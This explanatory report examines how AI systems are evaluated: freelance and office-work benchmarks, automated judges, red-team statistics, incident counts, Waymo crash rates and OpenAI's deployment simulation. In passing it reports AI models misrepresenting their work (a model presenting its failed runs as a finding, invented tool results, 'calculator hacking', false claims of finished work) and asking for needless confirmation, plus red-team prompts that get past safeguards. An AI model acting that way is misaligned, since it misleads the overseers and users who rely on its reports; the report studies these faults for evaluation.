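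The evaluators ask whether the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three people judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, compared with 71% for GDPval. But the index had very low scores at the time, so the higher figure doesn't show that evaluators agree on which projects deserve to pass. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would still agree 95% of the time, because both would fail almost everything.

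Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed 2.5% of projects. In nearly half of the failures the work looked amateurish, and in more than a third it was incomplete (for example, a video stopped early). The successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating something new from a simple prompt but bad at complicated editing or at following a precise brief with many steps.

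By July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead, the evaluators had also changed how they ran the agents:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 2.5% (Manus) | 16.1% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software for the agents | A command line or a simulated desktop | The developer's own coding agent, with control of a desktop and over 30 professional applications |
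| Review before submission | No separate reviewer | A critic agent sends work back until it is satisfied or the money runs out |

Chance can't explain the rise, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 5% and 12% to 21%. The set-up may explain some of it. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful, because agents tend to overrate their own work. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all ran with the newer set-up and scored about 6%, 8% and 16%, so the model evidently matters a great deal. Running one of the 2025 models with the 2026 tools would better show how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the set-up.

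It is debatable whether the newer set-up makes the comparison unfair. A company deploying an agent today would use current tools, so the later figure is a better guide to the performance the company would get, though it is less useful for judging how much the models themselves have improved.

In the newest result, from November 2026, the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, completed 41.3% of projects, up from about 2.5% a year earlier. The unqualified claim that AI can't do freelance work was nearly true in 2025 but is now badly out of date.

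### Can a model grade the work?

Human grading is slow, so both benchmarks' makers tried to automate it. OpenAI trained a model to predict which deliverable an expert would prefer. The model agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These rates don't show whether the model's errors systematically favor some deliverables over others.

On the Remote Labor Index they leaned heavily towards acceptance. The Center for AI Safety built an agent that opens both deliverables, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers tuned its threshold on four older agents until its overall acceptance rate matched the human one, about 3%. Then they used it on two newer models:

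| | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

If the judge marked all 240 projects, it accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 15. It must therefore have wrongly accepted at least 28 of the 225 bad ones, or 12%. On the older agents, it can't have accepted more than about 3% of the bad work. A 12% error rate would be tolerable if half of the deliverables were good, but only one in sixteen was, so the judge wrongly accepted more deliverables than there were good ones.

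The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging these projects takes the same computer skills that agents lack. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model alongside an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator. To notice how crude the model was, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and look at the shapes.

The critic loop may have made this worse. The newer agents revised their work until an AI reviewer approved it, which may have tailored the work to what AI reviewers rate highly. In that case, an automated judge would overrate it even if the judge's abilities had not changed since the tuning.

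The judge ranked the agents in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the Center for AI Safety considers it useful for tracking relative progress. It is more reliable for large differences between agents than small ones. The human evaluators put Opus 4.8 five projects ahead of GPT-5.5, while the judge put it only about two ahead.

It would be cheaper to have people check only the deliverables the judge accepts, which for GPT-5.5 would be 43 instead of 240. This would miss any good work the judge rejected, so people should also check a random sample of the rejects.

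### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, so it didn't need to find a representative set of jobs. In an earlier attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his regular tasks, and it failed all of them. The Epoch Automation Reports expand this to 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and designing research projects.

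Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the results with a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's work.

The leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer had made a clean and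 simple one.

A model can average 65% on a rubric and still produce no acceptable work. Suppose a rubric has 20 items and a task is finished only when all 20 are right. If a model gets each item right 95% of the time, independently, it finishes 36% of tasks. To finish half of them, it needs about 97% per item. Rubric scores could therefore rise slowly and steadily for a long time while the number of finished tasks stays near zero before rising quickly. The remaining items may also be the hard ones. Hong and colleagues say that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

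The choice of threshold affects results on other tests too. Fortune (2026) reported on an MIT study in which models from late 2025 reached a quality score of 7, labeled "minimally sufficient", on about 65% of tasks. The success rate never rose above 50% when the threshold was 9, or "superior". MIT's 65% has a different denominator from Epoch's 65%, because MIT counted tasks and Epoch counted rubric items within tasks.

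Epoch repeated the exercise on 17 November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch's standard for employees. Both lead Epoch's index of general capability, so the best models on a broad mix of benchmarks still couldn't take over these tasks unsupervised.

The choice of tasks limits what that result shows. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find out what AI still can't do, but a set that drops tasks once models can do them will always tend to show models falling short. If the chart task had stayed in and scored 100%, alongside 11 others averaging 65%, the average would have been about 68%, and one of the 12 tasks would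 have been ready to hand over.

The employee standard is also strict for a first attempt. A new hire who handed in a cluttered chart would get comments and quickly fix it. Epoch's own staff might not score 100% on every rubric either, just as some human patches didn't satisfy the maintainers in METR's study. The result is convincing evidence that Epoch can't yet leave these tasks to a model, but it doesn't show that the models would fail after a round of feedback.

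### Why did two tests give 47.6% and 2.5%?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index came out within about a month of each other. Both score AI by the share of tasks on which its work is at least as good as a professional's, but the best result on GDPval was 19 times the best result on the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 well-paid or large occupations | Freelancers on Upwork |
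| Human time per task | 7 hours on average | 28.9 hours on average, 11.5 at the median |
| Typical output | Documents, slides and spreadsheets, with some media and design files | Design, 3D, video, audio, web and data files |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation, who don't know which work is human | Trained evaluators, who compare the AI's work with a professional reference |
| Score | Average over several comparisons | Majority vote of three |
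| Best result, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Different models can't be the reason, since GPT-5 took both tests and scored only 1.67% on the Remote Labor Index.

The length of a task predicts its difficulty for AI agents fairly well in coding, but apparently not across a mix of trades. In the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rates don't fall as projects get longer, and if anything they rise slightly. The Center for AI Safety gave up on calculating time horizons for that reason. Agents still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, but they can make some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours.

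The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval's occupations produce a lot of text, which language models have always been best at. The index has many animation, architecture and 3D modelling projects, where an agent has to operate professional software and look critically at the result. 新智元 counted 72 file types in it. GDPval also has some video and design files, but proportionally fewer. The few index projects that agents completed in 2025 included reports and data retrieval, which are most like GDPval's tasks.

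The two standards differ more than their wording suggests. GDPval graders pick the better of two pieces of work or call a tie, so a tidy layout can decide a close comparison. The index's evaluators decide whether a client would pay for the work, and a missing file or a video that ends halfway is enough to fail it. They also know which deliverable is the professional's, which could make them harsher on the AI's.

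Disagreement between graders also makes very low scores unlikely on GDPval. If each judgement is a simple pass or fail, and graders make mistakes equally often in both directions, two graders who agree 71% of the time would each be wrong about 18% of the time. A model whose work was always worse than the human's would then score about 18%. Experts would spot very poor work more reliably than that, so the real minimum is lower, but averaging their verdicts is unlikely to produce a score of 2.5%. A majority vote removes many of these errors. Near 50%, mistakes in the two directions mostly cancel, so they don't explain GDPval's high score.

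These explanations are all plausible, but nobody can tell from the published scores how much each one contributes. A direct test would be to ask the Remote Labor Index's evaluators whether a client would accept some of the GDPval deliverables. If they found most of the 47.6% acceptable, the difference in scores would come mainly from the kind of work being tested. Until someone runs that test, a company whose staff write reports should pay more attention to GDPval, and an animation studio to the Remote Labor Index.

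### What realism costs

The most lifelike of the three sets is also the smallest. Epoch's models had their own accounts and had to find things out as an employee would, but there were only 11 tasks, so each task accounts for about nine percentage points of the score. Even if the models failed all 11, and the tasks were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 24%. With 240 tasks and no passes, the upper limit would be 1.2%.

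Large task sets take a lot of human work to build and grade. For each model on GDPval, OpenAI collected three attempts at each of 220 tasks and three grades for every attempt. Those 1,980 comparisons, at over an hour each, amount to about a year of full-time expert work (less if graders ranked several deliverables at once). The Remote Labor Index needs 720 human judgements per agent, and running the agent can cost up to $12,000 with a limit of $50 a project, or $36,000 with Fable 5's limit of $150. Building the index from finished projects saved a great deal of work, since commissioning all 240 again would take almost 7,000 hours.

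del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-Building Benchmarks*, propose having language models generate exams about occupational work, because tests of real tasks cost so much to write and update. That could cover far more occupations than any team of experts. But an exam question is a step back towards the clean prompt, and a model that writes the exam may leave out the same things that it would overlook in the job.

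Privacy also limits which work can go into a task set. The Remote Labor Index replaces personal details with invented ones, which works for a floor plan. GDPval excludes tasks that need such details. Much of the customer-service office's work needs them, since a dispute about a double charge can't be understood without the customer's payment history. The office can use its records internally, but it would have trouble publishing them, so outsiders couldn't check its result.

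Keeping tasks secret has a similar drawback. Only ten of the index's projects are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest, but also harder for anyone else to check them for faulty briefs. Epoch AI's benchmark review *Remote Labor Index* gives the verdict "Not enough info". Only people who can see the tasks can do an audit like OpenAI's of SWE-Bench Pro.

All three sets also leave out much of what surrounds a task at work. In a February 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Publications*, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham concluded that progress on benchmarks of "economic value" will go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to indicate full automation. An architect, for example, has to respond when a client changes their mind about the bathroom, but the index excludes projects that need direct contact with clients. It has to exclude them because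 two agents would otherwise face different clients, and nobody could compare their scores.

Of the work involved, renewing the tasks is the hardest to avoid. Tasks go out of date if the office never changes them, but if it replaces them all each year, it can't tell whether a higher score means a better model or easier tasks. It could keep 100 of its 200 tasks each year, replace the others, and run the old model again on the new ones. Suppose last year's model scored 63% on the old tasks and scores 70% on the replacements. The new tasks are then about seven points easier, so a new model that also scores 70% on them shows no improvement.

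## How often does harm occur, and what is the count divided by?

A few hundred tasks are enough to measure how often a model fails at office work, because those failures are common. Harmful failures, such as encouraging someone to hurt themselves, are usually much rarer. If one occurred in every 10,000 messages, an evaluator who read 200 ordinary messages would have about a 2% chance of seeing it. Evaluators therefore write prompts designed to provoke the failure, a practice known as red teaming.

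### Prompts that provoke failure

Suppose the customer-service office worries that customers could talk its model into refunds that break company policy. The office writes 200 manipulative messages, and the model gives in to 20 of them, a failure rate of 10%. If one real message in 1,000 is this manipulative, and the model never gives in to the others, the failure rate in use is

1/1,000 × 10% = 1 in 10,000 messages

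If a model responds harmfully to 10% of the manipulative messages in a test, and one real message in 50 is this manipulative, then harmful responses to such messages occur in 1 of every 500 real messages. Calculating this rate requires records of real use, because the test doesn't measure how common manipulative messages are.

The hard prompts are still an efficient way to find faults and to compare two versions of a model. They produced 20 failures in 200 messages, while finding 20 in ordinary traffic, at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, would take about 200,000 messages. They are also more relevant than ordinary traffic to deliberate attacks, because a customer who wants an improper refund can keep trying until a message works. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" on a safety benchmark under standard use, but every model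 tested did worse against prompts written to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from both hard tests and real traffic. The company chose test conversations that were likely to produce undesired responses, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It compared an updated GPT-5 with the previous version:

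| | Undesired responses on the hard test | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test showed the correct direction of change in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. Results from a hard test can therefore be misleading about the size of an improvement as well as the failure rate.

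### Turns, conversations and users

Even a rate from ordinary use can look small or large depending on the denominator. Suppose a model fails 10 times in 100,000 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. If failures are independent, the same calculation as for citation errors in a filing gives these shares:

| Denominator | Share with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Turns | 0.01% |
| Conversations of 10 turns | 0.1% |
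| Users who take 1,000 turns | 9.5% |

All three figures describe the same model. The rate per turn is useful to an engineer comparing two versions of it, while the rate per user shows how many people a failure will affect.

Real failures tend to cluster, because some users raise riskier subjects and a conversation that has gone wrong often stays wrong. Suppose the 100,000 turns come from 100 users, each with 100 ten-turn conversations. If the ten failures all involve different users, they affect 0.1% of conversations and 10% of users. If they all occur in one conversation, they affect 0.01% of conversations and 1% of users. Clustering reduces the number of people affected, but it may not reduce the harm. Ten replies that feed one person's delusion could be worse than one such reply to each of ten people.

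OpenAI's figures on suicide-related conversations show how much the denominator matters. The company estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The first figure amounts to 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

The two percentages also have different numerators. The message figure includes implicit signs, while the user figure covers only explicit ones, so dividing one by the other doesn't show how many such messages each person sent. The figures for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, are easier to compare because OpenAI describes the signs the same way in both. If users each sent 30 messages a week and the signs were spread independently across messages, about 0.3% of users would show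 them. At that rate, the reported 0.07% would mean that affected users sent about four such messages each.

These rates measure signs in what users write, not how often the model responds badly. If the 9% failure rate on the hard suicide test applied to 0.05% of messages, about 45 messages in a million would get an undesired reply. The true figure could be lower, since OpenAI chose the test conversations to be difficult.

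Detecting such rare messages is hard too. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis. A detector that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 1,090 messages in total, about 11 times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers 1.5 million ordinary consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The study classified conversations and didn't measure what happened to the users afterwards, so it doesn't show how often their views were actually distorted.

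The average also combines subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in some way. Software development made up around 40% of use and carried minimal risk. A companion app is therefore likely to have a much higher rate than a coding tool that uses the same model.

### When a test finds no failures

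A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

95% upper bound = 3 / n

By the rule of three, if an evaluator finds no failures in 1,000 representative conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, 100 million conversations would include 300,000 failures, though the true number could be zero. To bring the upper bound down to one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million conversations without a failure.

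Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to work out which safety claims a benchmark can support. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The chance that it misses a problem completely depends heavily on how common the problem is:

| True failure rate on such prompts | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
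|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The largest of the eight test sets in the paper has 2,100 prompts. This conclusion is more useful than dismissing safety benchmarks in general, because a developer can work out before a test which claims a clean result would support.

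The calculation assumes independent trials, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. When no prompt produces harm, the upper bound on the harm rate then rises from about 0.6% to about 1.1%.

Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 hard prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total. Between 4 and 20 of those could have been harmful, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Kaur also reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an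 exact denominator.

### How far are attack prompts from real chats?

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. A developer can get closer to ordinary use by running a new model on past conversations, but most red-team benchmarks consist of requests that someone wrote for the benchmark.

Kaur used two methods to measure how much the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench differ from 9,089 real queries taken from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One method scored prompts as similar if they shared distinctive words, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning.

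| | Shared words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity among benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Similarity between benchmark prompts and real chats | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real chats. This confirms that they don't represent ordinary use, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark is bad, because any set of prompts about one subject will be more alike than a mixture of prompts about recipes, homework and code.

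Kaur also points out that the real chats came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how similar the benchmarks are to real attacks. A benchmark that differs greatly from ordinary chats could be very close to what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would require a large public collection of real attacks, which Kaur doesn't believe exists. The two benchmarks are also similar enough that clean results on both are weaker evidence than clean results on two independent tests.

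Skilled attackers can produce stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts, but their success rate alone isn't enough to interpret a failed attack. Suppose a red team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model (90% compared with 10%). If the team can instead break 85% of acceptable models, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model (15% compared with 10%), so it provides little reassurance. Kaur suggests measuring the team's success rate on unsafe models by having it attack a model already known to be unsafe. A hundred attempts that build on each other count as one trial in this calculation, because they aren't independent.

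### Incident databases

Counts of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial prompts, but they usually have no denominator at all. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is a 55% rise, and it could have several causes:

reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm reported

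If use quadrupled and the share of harms reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by 61%. If use grew by half and the share reported halved, harm per use doubled. The count can't distinguish between such explanations, although they call for very different policies, as Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*. Counts of court cases over invented citations have the same problem.

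The count also depends on how incidents are collected. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and leans towards English-language media. The OECD's monitor automatically scans news in many languages and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) adds that both databases sometimes treat several related events as one entry, so even the numerator is uncertain.

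*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well media reports track a more complete record. It compared driverless-car entries in the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12. Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes incidents outside California and ones involving Teslas under human supervision.

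The number of media-reported incidents was flat, while the rate per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, rather than worse safety, explains the incident count. But the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates a rough incident rate for AI in general by dividing an index of incidents by an index of usage. The incident index combines media reports, lawsuits, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on moderation and banned accounts. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, computing volume and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and usage 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

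The fall in harm per use remained when Trout and colleagues removed any single data source, but a bias shared by several sources could still explain it. For example, if the share of harms reported had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, actual harm per use would not have changed. They suspect that underreporting of incidents has grown. Their only comparison within one company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by about 12%. Moderation actions also include harm that OpenAI prevented, and they rise when detection improves.

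Incident records can show what kinds of failure happen, and so reveal gaps in a benchmark, even when they don't provide a rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, warns that its counts reflect who publishes rather than how often agents fail. It also compares its records with InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read. InjecAgent's 1,054 test cases fall into only three of the registry's 12 categories of deployment surface.

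Even where records are good, people have to agree on what to count. Santoro describes three possible denominators for harm from AI in hospitals. In an invented hospital with ten harmful events, they might give these rates:

| Denominator | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from an AI system | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Decisions where a clinician responded to AI advice | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| Patient visits where AI was active | 10,000 | 0.1% |

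The middle option is closest to the moment when AI affects care, but most hospital records don't mark such decisions. None of the rates would show that AI caused the harm, because patients also come to harm without it. Showing cause requires a comparison group, such as the one in the second Penda trial.

### Crashes per mile

Miles driven are a natural denominator for driverless car crashes, but US companies have to report crashes but not mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless miles, so its competitors' crash rates are unknown. Santoro therefore goes too far in calling driverless cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist.

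Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

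A fair comparison has to match several things:

- **The kind of crash.** Driverless-car companies have had to report even minor contact, while drivers usually report only crashes with an injury or substantial damage.
- **Missing reports.** About 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction its advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%.
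- **The roads.** The human figures leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
- **The unit.** A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo counts its own vehicles, so the second figure is the right one to compare.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, although a journal published a version of the analysis at 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own study, *Rise of the machines* (2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of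 the 736 crashes qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

Skipping this step could have reversed the conclusion. Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles is about 1.3 per million miles, which implies a human rate of about 4. If the 22% also applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, counting every report would have put Waymo's rate at about 5.8 and made it look worse than human drivers. But reading reports by hand is slow, and Teoh and colleagues say it won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

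In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo's cars had a crash rate 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures cover different periods and kinds of crash, and only Waymo describes adjusting for driving in riskier parts of the city. Waymo can't yet adjust for time of day, which also affects crash rates. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so its results don't show how the cars compare with sober, attentive drivers.

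The rule of three also works for miles. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, which gives an upper bound of about 0.045 per million miles. That is below the human rate of 0.15, so it is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have these crashes less often than human drivers. The cars had none in Atlanta either, but they drove only 8.6 million miles there. The upper bound for Atlanta is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, and cars that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no serious-injury crashes over that distance.

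## Can records of past use predict how a new model will behave?

A chatbot developer can estimate a new model's failure rates before release because users have already written the kinds of messages it will receive, whereas Waymo can count crashes only after its cars have driven. Evaluators can use records of past use to calculate the share of each kind of task, which they need for reweighting, and to rerun real prompts on the new model.

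Companies keep most of these records private. Anthropic, for example, has published figures on how Claude's use divides among tasks, but not the conversations behind them. Public collections of real chats include LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes WildChat as a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's makers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their chats.

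Both kinds of record reflect who used a model and what they expected it to do well. WildChat's users knew that strangers might read their messages, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects. People also stop asking for things that don't work. Suppose contested claims are 25% of the customer-service office's work but only 5% of its model's log, because staff learned to handle those claims themselves. A new model succeeds at 50% of contested claims and 90% of everything else. Its success rate is 88% when weighted by the log, but 80% if staff hand over all their work.

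### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers described deployment simulation, which tests an unreleased model by having it continue real conversations that people had with an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
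2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and stop changing it. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If a customer once wrote "you charged me AGAIN", the simulation keeps that message, discards the old model's reply and records how the new model answers.

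The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement to depend on the model. Most of the other nine involved deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before they looked at the real rates. They applied the method to the earlier releases retrospectively.

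### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, a set of conversations where earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts predicted it in 7.

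That gap is less decisive than it looks. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts involved extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. This is a weakness in the test, but in the other ten cases the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the 14 smaller changes, the difficult prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by at least 1.5-fold, so the simulation's 12-in-13 record doesn't apply to every new forecast.

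Forecasting the rate itself is harder than forecasting its direction. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Cases per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
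| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the method's best result, because the simulation correctly predicted that the rate would triple. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across three releases. If a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 turns were off by that factor, the real rate would be either 15 or about 6.7.

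But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5-fold. On the measure that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance, the simulation was no better overall than this assumption. They say this is because many rates hardly changed between the two models, and because the simulation has its own bias, which matters most where rates changed little. The simulation was closer than the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9.

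The registered measure also gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few categories decide the result. The total would favour the simulation if fabricated facts were excluded, and would count against it much more heavily if the invented tool results were. Twenty categories from one release are too few to settle whether the simulation is better on average, but they suggest that it is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

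For six of nine kinds of harmful content, the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than estimates based on the difficult prompts. In the blind analysis, they had been more accurate for eight. After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and each correction made the simulation look worse by comparison.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

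Calculator hacking occurs when a model uses a web browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched for the answer. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that auditing a simulated deployment would have revealed the problem before release. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

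The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall by about 85% for GPT-5.4. Instead, the rate tripled, making it 21 times the forecast. Over 100 million turns, that is about 35,000 cases rather than the predicted 1,700.

An error like this can arise because users' conversations changed after the release, or because the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions of real use. The researchers separated the two by having GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations. Any difference between that result and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from imperfect reproduction, since the conversations are the right ones. The difference between GPT-5.4's rates on its own conversations and on GPT-5.2's shows the effect of the change in conversations. The two errors multiply:

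forecast ÷ real rate = effect of changed conversations × effect of imperfect reproduction

If changed conversations halve the forecast and imperfect reproduction doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

If reproduction had been perfect, the largest error for any GPT-5.4 category would have been about 2.5-fold, so imperfect reproduction must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search today won't return what it returned in December.

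Changes in conversations over time matter less but are harder to eliminate. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from updates to ChatGPT's hidden instructions rather than from users. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in July, gives a median reproduction error after the repairs of 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar faults. The repairs also changed the measurements so much that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

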